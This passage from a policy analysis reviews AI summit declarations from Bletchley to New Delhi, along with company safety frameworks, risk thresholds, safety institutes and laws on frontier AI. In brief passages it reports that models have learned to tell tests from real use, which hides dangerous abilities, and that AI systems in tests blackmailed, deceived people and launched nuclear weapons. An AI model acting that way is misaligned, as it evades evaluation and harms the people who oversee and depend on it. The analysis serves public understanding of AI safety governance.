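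| Subject | Place in the renamed institute's work |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | Kept, according to the letter; absent from the press release |
| Bias | Dropped; left to other programmes in Kyle's department |
| Freedom of speech | Dropped |
| Disinformation | Not mentioned in either document |

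Kyle referred to loss of control without using the term, so the reference is easy to miss. Citing the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. He made the same point in a written statement to Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The press release alone would wrongly suggest that the institute had narrowed its work to misuse.

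It is less clear how much changed in practice. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. But the new team, which would work with the interior ministry, extended the institute's work on ordinary crime. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle connected the new name with the Paris refusal and said that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

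That fairly describes the name and the decision on bias. It would be misleading if "safety" meant the severe risks named at Bletchley and Seoul, since the institute kept all of them in its remit. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, still describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

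### Whether Britain followed Washington

Many observers suspected that Britain had refused to sign in order to please the Trump administration. The prime minister's spokesman denied it, saying "This isn't about the US," and Alex Norris, a minister, gave a similar answer the next morning in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British people’* (2025). These denials are weak evidence, because a government that had refused for that reason would have said the same.

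The timing encouraged the suspicion. On Monday 10 February, after the American objections had become public, Kyle said that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On Tuesday the prime minister's spokesperson said that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, because newspapers had been reporting those reasons and Kyle, a cabinet minister, had discussed American influence the day before.

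Britain also had a motive for refusing, because its government was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who had just decided to impose tariffs on imported steel and aluminium that would affect British exporters. The British trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with the United States. According to heise, some reports said the British government saw little sense in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) recorded speculation that Britain wanted to encourage American engagement, but also reported that Clark insisted there were parts of the text "we didn't quite agree with".

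Britain, however, joined the sustainability coalition even though the Americans disliked the word "sustainability". A government simply copying Washington would probably have stayed out. Britain's complaint about security also matched what it had wanted since 2023, and the renamed institute kept studying the dangers that the statement left out. The renaming is weaker evidence of independence, because although Kyle kept the severe risks, he also removed "safety" from the name and bias from the remit, and people around Trump had criticised work on bias as "woke".

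Britain's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its decisions at other summits, where it endorsed texts that lacked detail about security. It signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, which named no risk domain, though the ministers' statement supplied the detail a day later. In 2026 both Britain and the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which named no severe risk either.

Britain probably had a genuine complaint, and the American refusal probably made it much easier to act on. Signing would have set Britain apart from the United States in a tense week for trade, and refusing alone would have offended France over a non-binding text that Britain mostly agreed with. The government has not published its drafting proposals, the only evidence that could show how strongly British officials felt about security before they knew the American position.

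### The refusals and the missing risks

The two governments objected to the Paris approach for opposite reasons. Vance thought governments worried too much about safety, although US officials reportedly objected to the statement's language on inclusion, sustainability and multilateralism. British ministers said the statement neglected security. A paragraph on biological weapons and cyberattacks might have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but the language that US officials reportedly opposed would have remained.

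The American refusal also does not explain why the severe risks were missing. France had left them out of its priorities in November 2024, while Biden was still president. If France had later cut them to satisfy Trump's officials, it would have had at least as much reason to cut "inclusive" and "sustainable", but it kept both words in the title.

Some people at the summit shared the British government's complaint but not its politics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, that the statement's only method for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, also defending safety, objected to the signal Britain sent by not signing. He told the BBC that the country risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on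 safe AI.

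## The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026

A year after they refused to sign in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which India released on 21 February 2026. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safe" or "safety". It also leaves out "inclusive" and "sustainable", which American officials had reportedly disliked in the Paris statement.

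### The seven pillars

India organised the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, each with its own working group, and the declaration has a short passage on each pillar. Carnegie India (2025), a think tank in New Delhi, listed the working groups, and two of the groups' names differ in substance from the declaration's headings.

| Working group | Heading in the declaration | Initiative mentioned there |
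|---|---|---|
| Democratization of AI resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to the basic resources for AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |
| Safe and trusted AI | **Secure** and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and tests |
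| Science | Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | **Access** for Social Empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation, and efficiency | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles and a handbook on infrastructure |

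Most passages describe a benefit that AI could bring and then mention an initiative. The governments use the word "voluntary" ten times and promise no money. Under five of the seven pillars they only "take note" of the initiative, a cautious phrase that governments had also used in Paris for earlier commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) says that the charter committed nations to expanding affordable access to AI, but governments do not commit to a charter by taking note of it. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in Carnegie India's essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself.

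The governments came closest to naming a problem in the passage on resilience, where they recognised AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. They wrote about work only in terms of skills and training. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary said she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). The subject was relevant to India, the host, which has millions of technology workers whose tasks AI can increasingly do.

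### The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI"

Any mention of severe risks would belong in the declaration's passage on "Secure and Trusted AI". The governments opened that passage by calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to the benefits of the technology. Governments made much the same argument in Paris, but there they also named a danger.

In New Delhi the governments wrote instead that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They didn't specify what these were aspects of, or whose security they meant. The phrase could refer to the theft of a model, a chatbot that leaks patients' records or a terrorist seeking help with a virus. It is vaguer and much weaker than the wording at Bletchley, where governments called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI.

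They then recognised the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Security in AI systems is the most specific item, since it suggests protecting the systems from attack. That is part of cybersecurity, which governments had named as a risk domain at Bletchley. But in New Delhi they did not connect security with any possible harm, so they named no risk domain in this paragraph, and they named no source of risk.

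"Secure" is also usually a narrower word than "safe". Hospital software that no intruder can alter is secure, but it is still unsafe if it recommends the wrong doses. Governments had already named specific security dangers in the earlier texts, which counts against Singh and colleagues' argument that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to cover the security implications of AI.

The most practical part of the paragraph is the Trusted AI Commons, a platform of technical resources, tests and good practices that anyone can adapt. A health ministry without its own testing institute could use one of the platform's tests on a product before buying it. Whether the platform helps with severe risks will depend on which tests people contribute, and the governments did not ask for any in particular.

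Some news reports made the declaration sound more specific than it is. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the declaration took a cautious tone on risks ranging "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these. Fortune listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but neither "ethical" nor "transparency" appears in the text.

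### Drafts and replaced words

EU records again give the best view of the negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that the European Commission had announced by 15 January that it meant to join talks on a declaration. National officials were scheduled to exchange views on the summit on 29 January, according to the Council's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). They received the revised draft on 10 February, and three days later the Council sent delegations the text that the Commission would endorse.

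India corrected the grammar and spelling before publication, but the paragraph on secure AI is the same in both drafts and the final text.

The headings already read "Secure" and "Access" on 10 February, so the change from "Safe" and "Inclusion" came earlier. The name of the shared collection of tools probably changed in the same way. Singh and colleagues report that the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a global repository for testing and evaluating AI systems, which sounds much like the Trusted AI Commons. The label "revised" implies an earlier draft, but none is public, and nobody has said which government asked for the new wording.

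India's government freely used the words that were removed, so it had little reason to remove them except to win over somebody else. Perrigo saw government posters across Delhi that read "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, called at the opening for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for putting "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

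The United States seems most likely to have requested the changes, given its reported objections in Paris, but India had co-chaired that summit and could have made them without being asked. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for "safety" to appear in the declaration. American officials don't reject the word everywhere. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points out that White House guidance to federal agencies in April 2025 gave priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

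### What India wanted

India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, and it wanted to speak for the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Singh and colleagues describe its position as a "third way" between the approaches of the major AI powers. In this approach, governments should worry less about who builds the most capable model and more about whether AI reaches the people earlier technologies have served badly.

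Much of the demand from developing countries was for computing power. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune. India's government had gathered over 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in a subsidised national facility, according to its Press Information Bureau. The government was aiming for 100,000 by the end of 2026. Few other developing countries could attempt anything similar. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, renewed his call for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address*.

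A country that rents its computing power from abroad also depends on the supplier's goodwill. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". In the declaration, governments recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources, but they did not mention the fund or the concentration of those resources in two countries. The Paris statement had mentioned market concentration, though only briefly.

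India also had national interests to pursue. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper from an Indian defence think tank, recommended outcomes that matched the country's strategic interests. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Much of it would probably come from Indian conglomerates, since Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Several American companies also announced projects in India. A host seeking this much investment has a reason to prefer a declaration about adopting AI to one about its dangers.

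The declaration that India released on 21 February does not mention false or manipulated content, the one danger that governments had named in Paris, but this omission doesn't show that the host had stopped worrying about it. Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, reported that new Indian rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February, during the summit. Online platforms must remove content within three hours of the authorities flagging it, or two hours if it is sexual, and must permanently label synthetic material.

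### The American offer and the American signature

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On the same Friday, he told the other governments that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The next day, India published a declaration whose endorsers included the United States.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that governance "must be local" because it should serve the interests of particular people. He accepted that earning trust in AI required policies to protect the public interest, and he wanted American legislators to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. In his view, too many international forums still had an "atmosphere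 of fear", and he compared the danger with what had happened to nuclear power, a source of abundance that countries had left unused for decades.

He also claimed that policies focused on "safety and speculative risks" protect established companies and isolate developing countries from the AI economy. This could be true of rules that every user of AI has to follow, since a small firm in Nairobi can afford fewer lawyers than Google. The claim is less convincing for the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, which would apply to the developers of the most capable models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Those thresholds could still affect developing countries by delaying a model or raising its price, but Kratsios did not make that argument.

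The alternative he offered was American technology. In the American AI Exports Program, the government promotes a package of chips, data centres, models and applications that other countries can buy. Kratsios said that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's own people, and did not require a country to build everything itself. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several additions to the programme:

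- a National Champions Initiative, to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages
- a new fund at the World Bank and loans from American agencies
- a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers, within the Peace Corps, to help countries put AI to use
- work on standards for AI agents

These offers respond to real shortages of both money and engineers in many developing countries. Kratsios said that America's four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than 200 times the fund that Guterres wanted. He also promised, "They build it; it's yours." But a buyer who owns the data centre may still need the seller for new chips, repairs and better models, so Mensch's concern about the off switch applies to American exports too.

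India accepted part of the offer. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for chips and minerals. India and the United States also signed a bilateral statement that day, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Dawn. China could also endorse the declaration issued the next day.

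Nobody in Washington has explained in detail why the United States signed the declaration, but the text makes the decision easy to understand. It never uses the word "governance". Governments promised to respect "national sovereignty" and national laws, and their statement on policy frameworks and the public interest is close to what Kratsios said about trust. Brookings thought the endorsement might mean the administration was somewhat open to voluntary cooperation, even though it opposed binding rules and new international bodies.

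The EU endorsed the same text but described it differently. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) said that the EU was "strengthening global AI governance" by endorsing the declaration. The EU and the United States could both sign because the declaration does not resolve their disagreement over global governance.

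### What the companies promised

On 19 February, two days before the declaration appeared, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI developers. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group names eleven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Canada's Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

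In the first commitment, companies agreed to analyse their records of how people use AI and publish anonymous, combined figures by the next summit, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. For instance, a labour ministry might learn that accountants in its country had begun to hand most of their routine work to AI, and could plan retraining before unemployment figures showed a problem.

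The second commitment is about testing AI systems in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected. If a medical chatbot gives the right dose in English but the wrong one in Assamese, a company that tests it only in English will miss the fault. The companies are to work with governments and others on data and tests for such languages, but each may choose its own tools and methods. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw announces two commitments and then reads out four, but the last three are variations on this one.

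Fortune called the New Delhi commitments "a pair of safety commitments", which is misleading. Better testing in Assamese could prevent accidents, and might reveal that a model answers dangerous requests in one language that it refuses in another. But the companies did not make this an aim. The commitments neither repeat nor cancel the promise about thresholds that 16 companies made in Seoul. They are more definite than the governments' declaration, because anyone can check at the next summit whether the companies have published their figures. The Asia Group expected the companies to report progress through an existing framework for the G7's code of conduct.

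### From 86 countries to 90

India apparently delayed the declaration by a day to gather more signatures. On the Friday, Vaishnaw said over 70 had signed and he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. That explanation fits the drafts, whose wording had been stable for more than a week.

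| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total | New endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| Copy from the Indian embassy in Belgrade | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Indian foreign ministry's list | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The first row shows why some reports gave 86 and others 88. Dawn counted only countries, while TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* listed "86 countries and two international organisations". The third row comes from *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. One of the Carnegie India essays counts the two organisations twice by giving 92 countries plus the organisations.

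The Indian foreign ministry's list of endorsers includes twelve African countries, compared with seven in Paris, which supports India's claim to have widened the summit series. But Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are missing. Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, is also missing.

### Whether wide agreement was worth a general text

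Critics of the summits expected little from New Delhi. In January, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argued in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had been "diluted over time". After the declaration came out, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises". She added that its wide endorsement, especially by the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

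The declaration's text supports the complaint about generic promises. The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about industry, because Cuba, Iran and China also endorsed the declaration, and they have no obvious wish to please American companies. Governments of every kind will sign a text that requires nothing of them, so the long list of names doesn't show who shaped the wording. Apar Gupta of India's Internet Freedom Foundation objected instead to the summit's design. He told Krishnan that it treated global technology companies "as equals to national governments" and so made it normal for them to shape the rules they would have to follow.

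Singh and colleagues, who give the main defence of the declaration, take its endorsement by all the G7 countries, China and Russia as a sign that India had balanced very different approaches to AI. They also think it proved that a developing country can set the terms of a major discussion about technology. The Asia Group credits the declaration's non-binding language with making it easier for varied governments to take part.

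The disagreement is about whether a general text makes a more specific one easier to agree later. The New Delhi text may do so, because it kept the United States in the series after its refusal in Paris and brought in Russia, which had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi text committed them to less. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that the other signatories mattered much. He told Perrigo that frontier AI production was so concentrated in the United States, with some in China, that other countries had little leverage to force a global conversation.

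Stuart Russell, who had called the Paris statement's approach to safety meaningless, said the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Dawn applied his remarks to the declaration, but Fortune applied them to the companies' promises, which is the better fit.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Severe risks also came up outside the corridors, when Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of his scientific report on them in New Delhi.

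## Work on severe risks outside the declarations

Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 hoped to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but none have appeared. Work on severe risks continued in company policies, a scientific report, state testing institutes and new laws, and some of it is more specific than anything governments wrote at a summit.

### The thresholds that governments did not set

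In January 2026, twenty months after Seoul, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the ministers wanted. There is also no public sign that governments exchanged proposals in Paris.

The nearest equivalent was a panel discussion on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, linked it to the ministers' ambition in Seoul. The British AI safety institute and the OECD invited people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account, cites an American aviation standard as a model of precision. Under that standard, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than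 one in a billion per hour of flight.

Participants thought it would be hard to do the same for frontier AI because the systems keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and people use one model for thousands of purposes. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. The organisers' closing list of open questions included what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold, which ministers had also left open in Seoul.

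Experts had not settled how to set thresholds either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, whom OECD staff and academic researchers surveyed in the autumn of 2024. Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them and that governments should be able to enforce them. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or how many levels there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. The results came out in August 2025, six months after the ministers' target date.

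A provisional proposal was possible despite these difficulties, since several companies wrote their own thresholds during the same months.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers agreed their statement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary but fairly demanding. Each company was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages severe risks, before the Paris summit. In it, the company would:

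- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them and give examples
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached one, which in the extreme meant not developing or deploying the model at all

The companies also promised to test their models before release and to consider results from outside evaluators. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes in public.

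The commitments name no risk domain. Each company could decide whether "severe risks" included biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and how much of each risk was intolerable. Companies were to take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". The ministers had imagined one set of thresholds that many governments would accept, but the companies promised up to 16 separate sets.

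Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) named them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, reported on 19 February that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met the commitments. This is a strict test, since a company that published a framework with one element missing would fail it.

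A simpler test is whether a company has published a framework for severe risks at all. Twelve of the 20 companies have done so, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

| Status | Original 16 signatories | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
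| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The total was still 12 in March 2026, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) revised their study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had France's Mistral. The deadline had passed, and RUSI noted that the Paris programme included no follow-up with the companies on this promise.

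### How good the frameworks are

The companies' frameworks commonly cover cyberattacks, which the Seoul ministers left out of their statement. Participants in the Paris panel observed that companies often set thresholds for three kinds of risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cybersecurity, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction.

The thresholds vary greatly in precision. Jackson and colleagues compared those for cyberattacks as they stood in January 2026. Magic's, one of the few with numbers, is reached if a model cuts an expert attacker's costs of finding unknown software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" for high-impact attacks and to harm at "severe scale", which leaves the company to judge what is sufficient and severe. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes,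 such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company. xAI relied on its models refusing harmful requests and planned to add thresholds later. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but set no thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. But the criteria follow a model of risk management that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had helped to write. The scores also measure what companies put on paper, which may differ from what they do.

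In the study, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies in July 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers included Stuart Russell and other researchers known for their concern about advanced AI, which may have influenced the grades. This matters less for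 the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments "without clear justification". Where that is true, the company has used the Seoul text's permission to change its approach but ignored the attached condition.

Mistral rejected the whole approach. It told Axios that its critics penalised open models, even though users can add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The second point is fair, and most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues would agree with it. But Mistral had promised to publish a framework, and doing so would have made its own decisions less private.

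### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, and its authors have kept writing about severe risks throughout. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in the month of the New Delhi summit. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
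- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own decisions

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers all the dangers that governments named at Bletchley and Seoul. It concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and quotes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration to explain that choice. The report was published days before many of the governments behind that declaration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

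According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. Models had also become better at telling a test from ordinary use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This problem affects all testing, including the experiments governments would need to apply a threshold.

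Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, France and the United Kingdom, nominated experts to advise on the report. The United States is not on the published list. The British institute provides much of the secretariat, but the writers had full control of the content. They make no policy recommendations, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, including those that nominated advisers.

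Besides nominating an adviser, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote a foreword to the scientific report. In it, he described dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments (promises to add a safeguard if a model gains a certain ability) as practical ways to reduce serious failures. The declaration his government released the same month mentions neither. India was evidently willing to discuss severe risks in a report that other governments did not have to endorse.

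### The network of AI safety institutes

The leaders who met by video in Seoul also backed a network of AI safety institutes. Most of its early members were countries at that meeting, and Kenya was the only African member. Australia and Canada have since founded institutes, and India announced one in January 2025.

The institutes compare methods and test models together. In July 2025 they ran a joint exercise on how to test whether AI agents leak sensitive information or create cybersecurity risks. Two institutes may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they set up their tests differently. Common methods would let governments compare results, which they must be able to do before they can apply a shared threshold consistently.

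In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name describes the technical work fairly well and omits the word "safety", which the British institute had dropped from its own name in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

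Most of the institutes study models without regulating them, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents from a company, evaluate its models and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The network cannot stop a release. It is the closest remaining effort to the governments' threshold plan, but it has taken on only the measurement, and its members have not published a common list of severe risks or the levels at which they become intolerable.

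### Laws and official guidance that name the dangers

Lawmakers and officials have named severe risks much more directly than the recent declarations have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the main texts in Europe, the United States and China.

| Text | Severe risks named | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Nobody by itself, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act |
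| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; models that evade their developer's control | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control | Large AI developers |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025 | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons; loss of human control | Nobody |

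The EU calls its four dangers "systemic risks", but the scientific report uses that term differently, for its third group of risks. In the report, unemployment caused by AI is a systemic risk and a biological attack is not, while in the EU code it is the other way round.

A company that signs the code has to write a safety and security framework before it puts a model on the market. It must define tiers of risk by what models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when it might develop a model beyond the highest tier, which gives officials time to prepare. The code also sets deadlines for reporting accidents, such as two days for one that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A company may refuse to sign, but it must then prove in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

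California's law turns voluntary frameworks into legal obligations by requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as one. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to "consider" stopping development is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a measurable level.

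These laws made part of the Seoul commitments legally binding. Companies had volunteered to publish a document for the summit, and officials in Brussels and California could now ask for it and penalise companies that did not comply. Companies still mostly decide for themselves where risk becomes intolerable, and the laws do not set one level for every developer.

China did not endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but its updated framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles. In February 2025, the month it endorsed the Paris statement, China released a national emergency plan that listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. It also has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, including security assessments before release, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules deal mainly with content and information security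 and much less with catastrophe.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, so it could in principle restore the wide agreement that began at Bletchley. A 2025 General Assembly resolution created two AI bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution's full title, given in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), refers to the bodies' "terms of reference and modalities", meaning what they do and how they work. The resolution does not oblige any government to act on the bodies' findings.

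The panel covers more than the report that Bengio leads. Bengio and colleagues list the panel among the assessments that consider broader concerns, such as human rights, fairness and privacy, and say they narrowed their own scope partly to complement it. The panel may cover severe risks, but it has no special mandate to focus on them.

When governments met for the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, speakers were much blunter than the New Delhi Declaration. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist, Axios reported. Russell told the meeting that AI systems had blackmailed and deceived people and launched nuclear weapons in tests, which he considered warnings of present danger. No government had to endorse either statement.

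### American measures in 2026

In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios criticised policies based on "speculative risks". By the summer of 2026, the American government was intervening in the release of particular models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

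On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

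No government had used comparable force on the basis of a summit declaration. In Seoul, ministers had named dangers but done nothing to enforce their views. American officials could now stop a model's release. But in early November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies and other countries therefore cannot tell from public rules which abilities would lead officials to hold back a model, or at what level.

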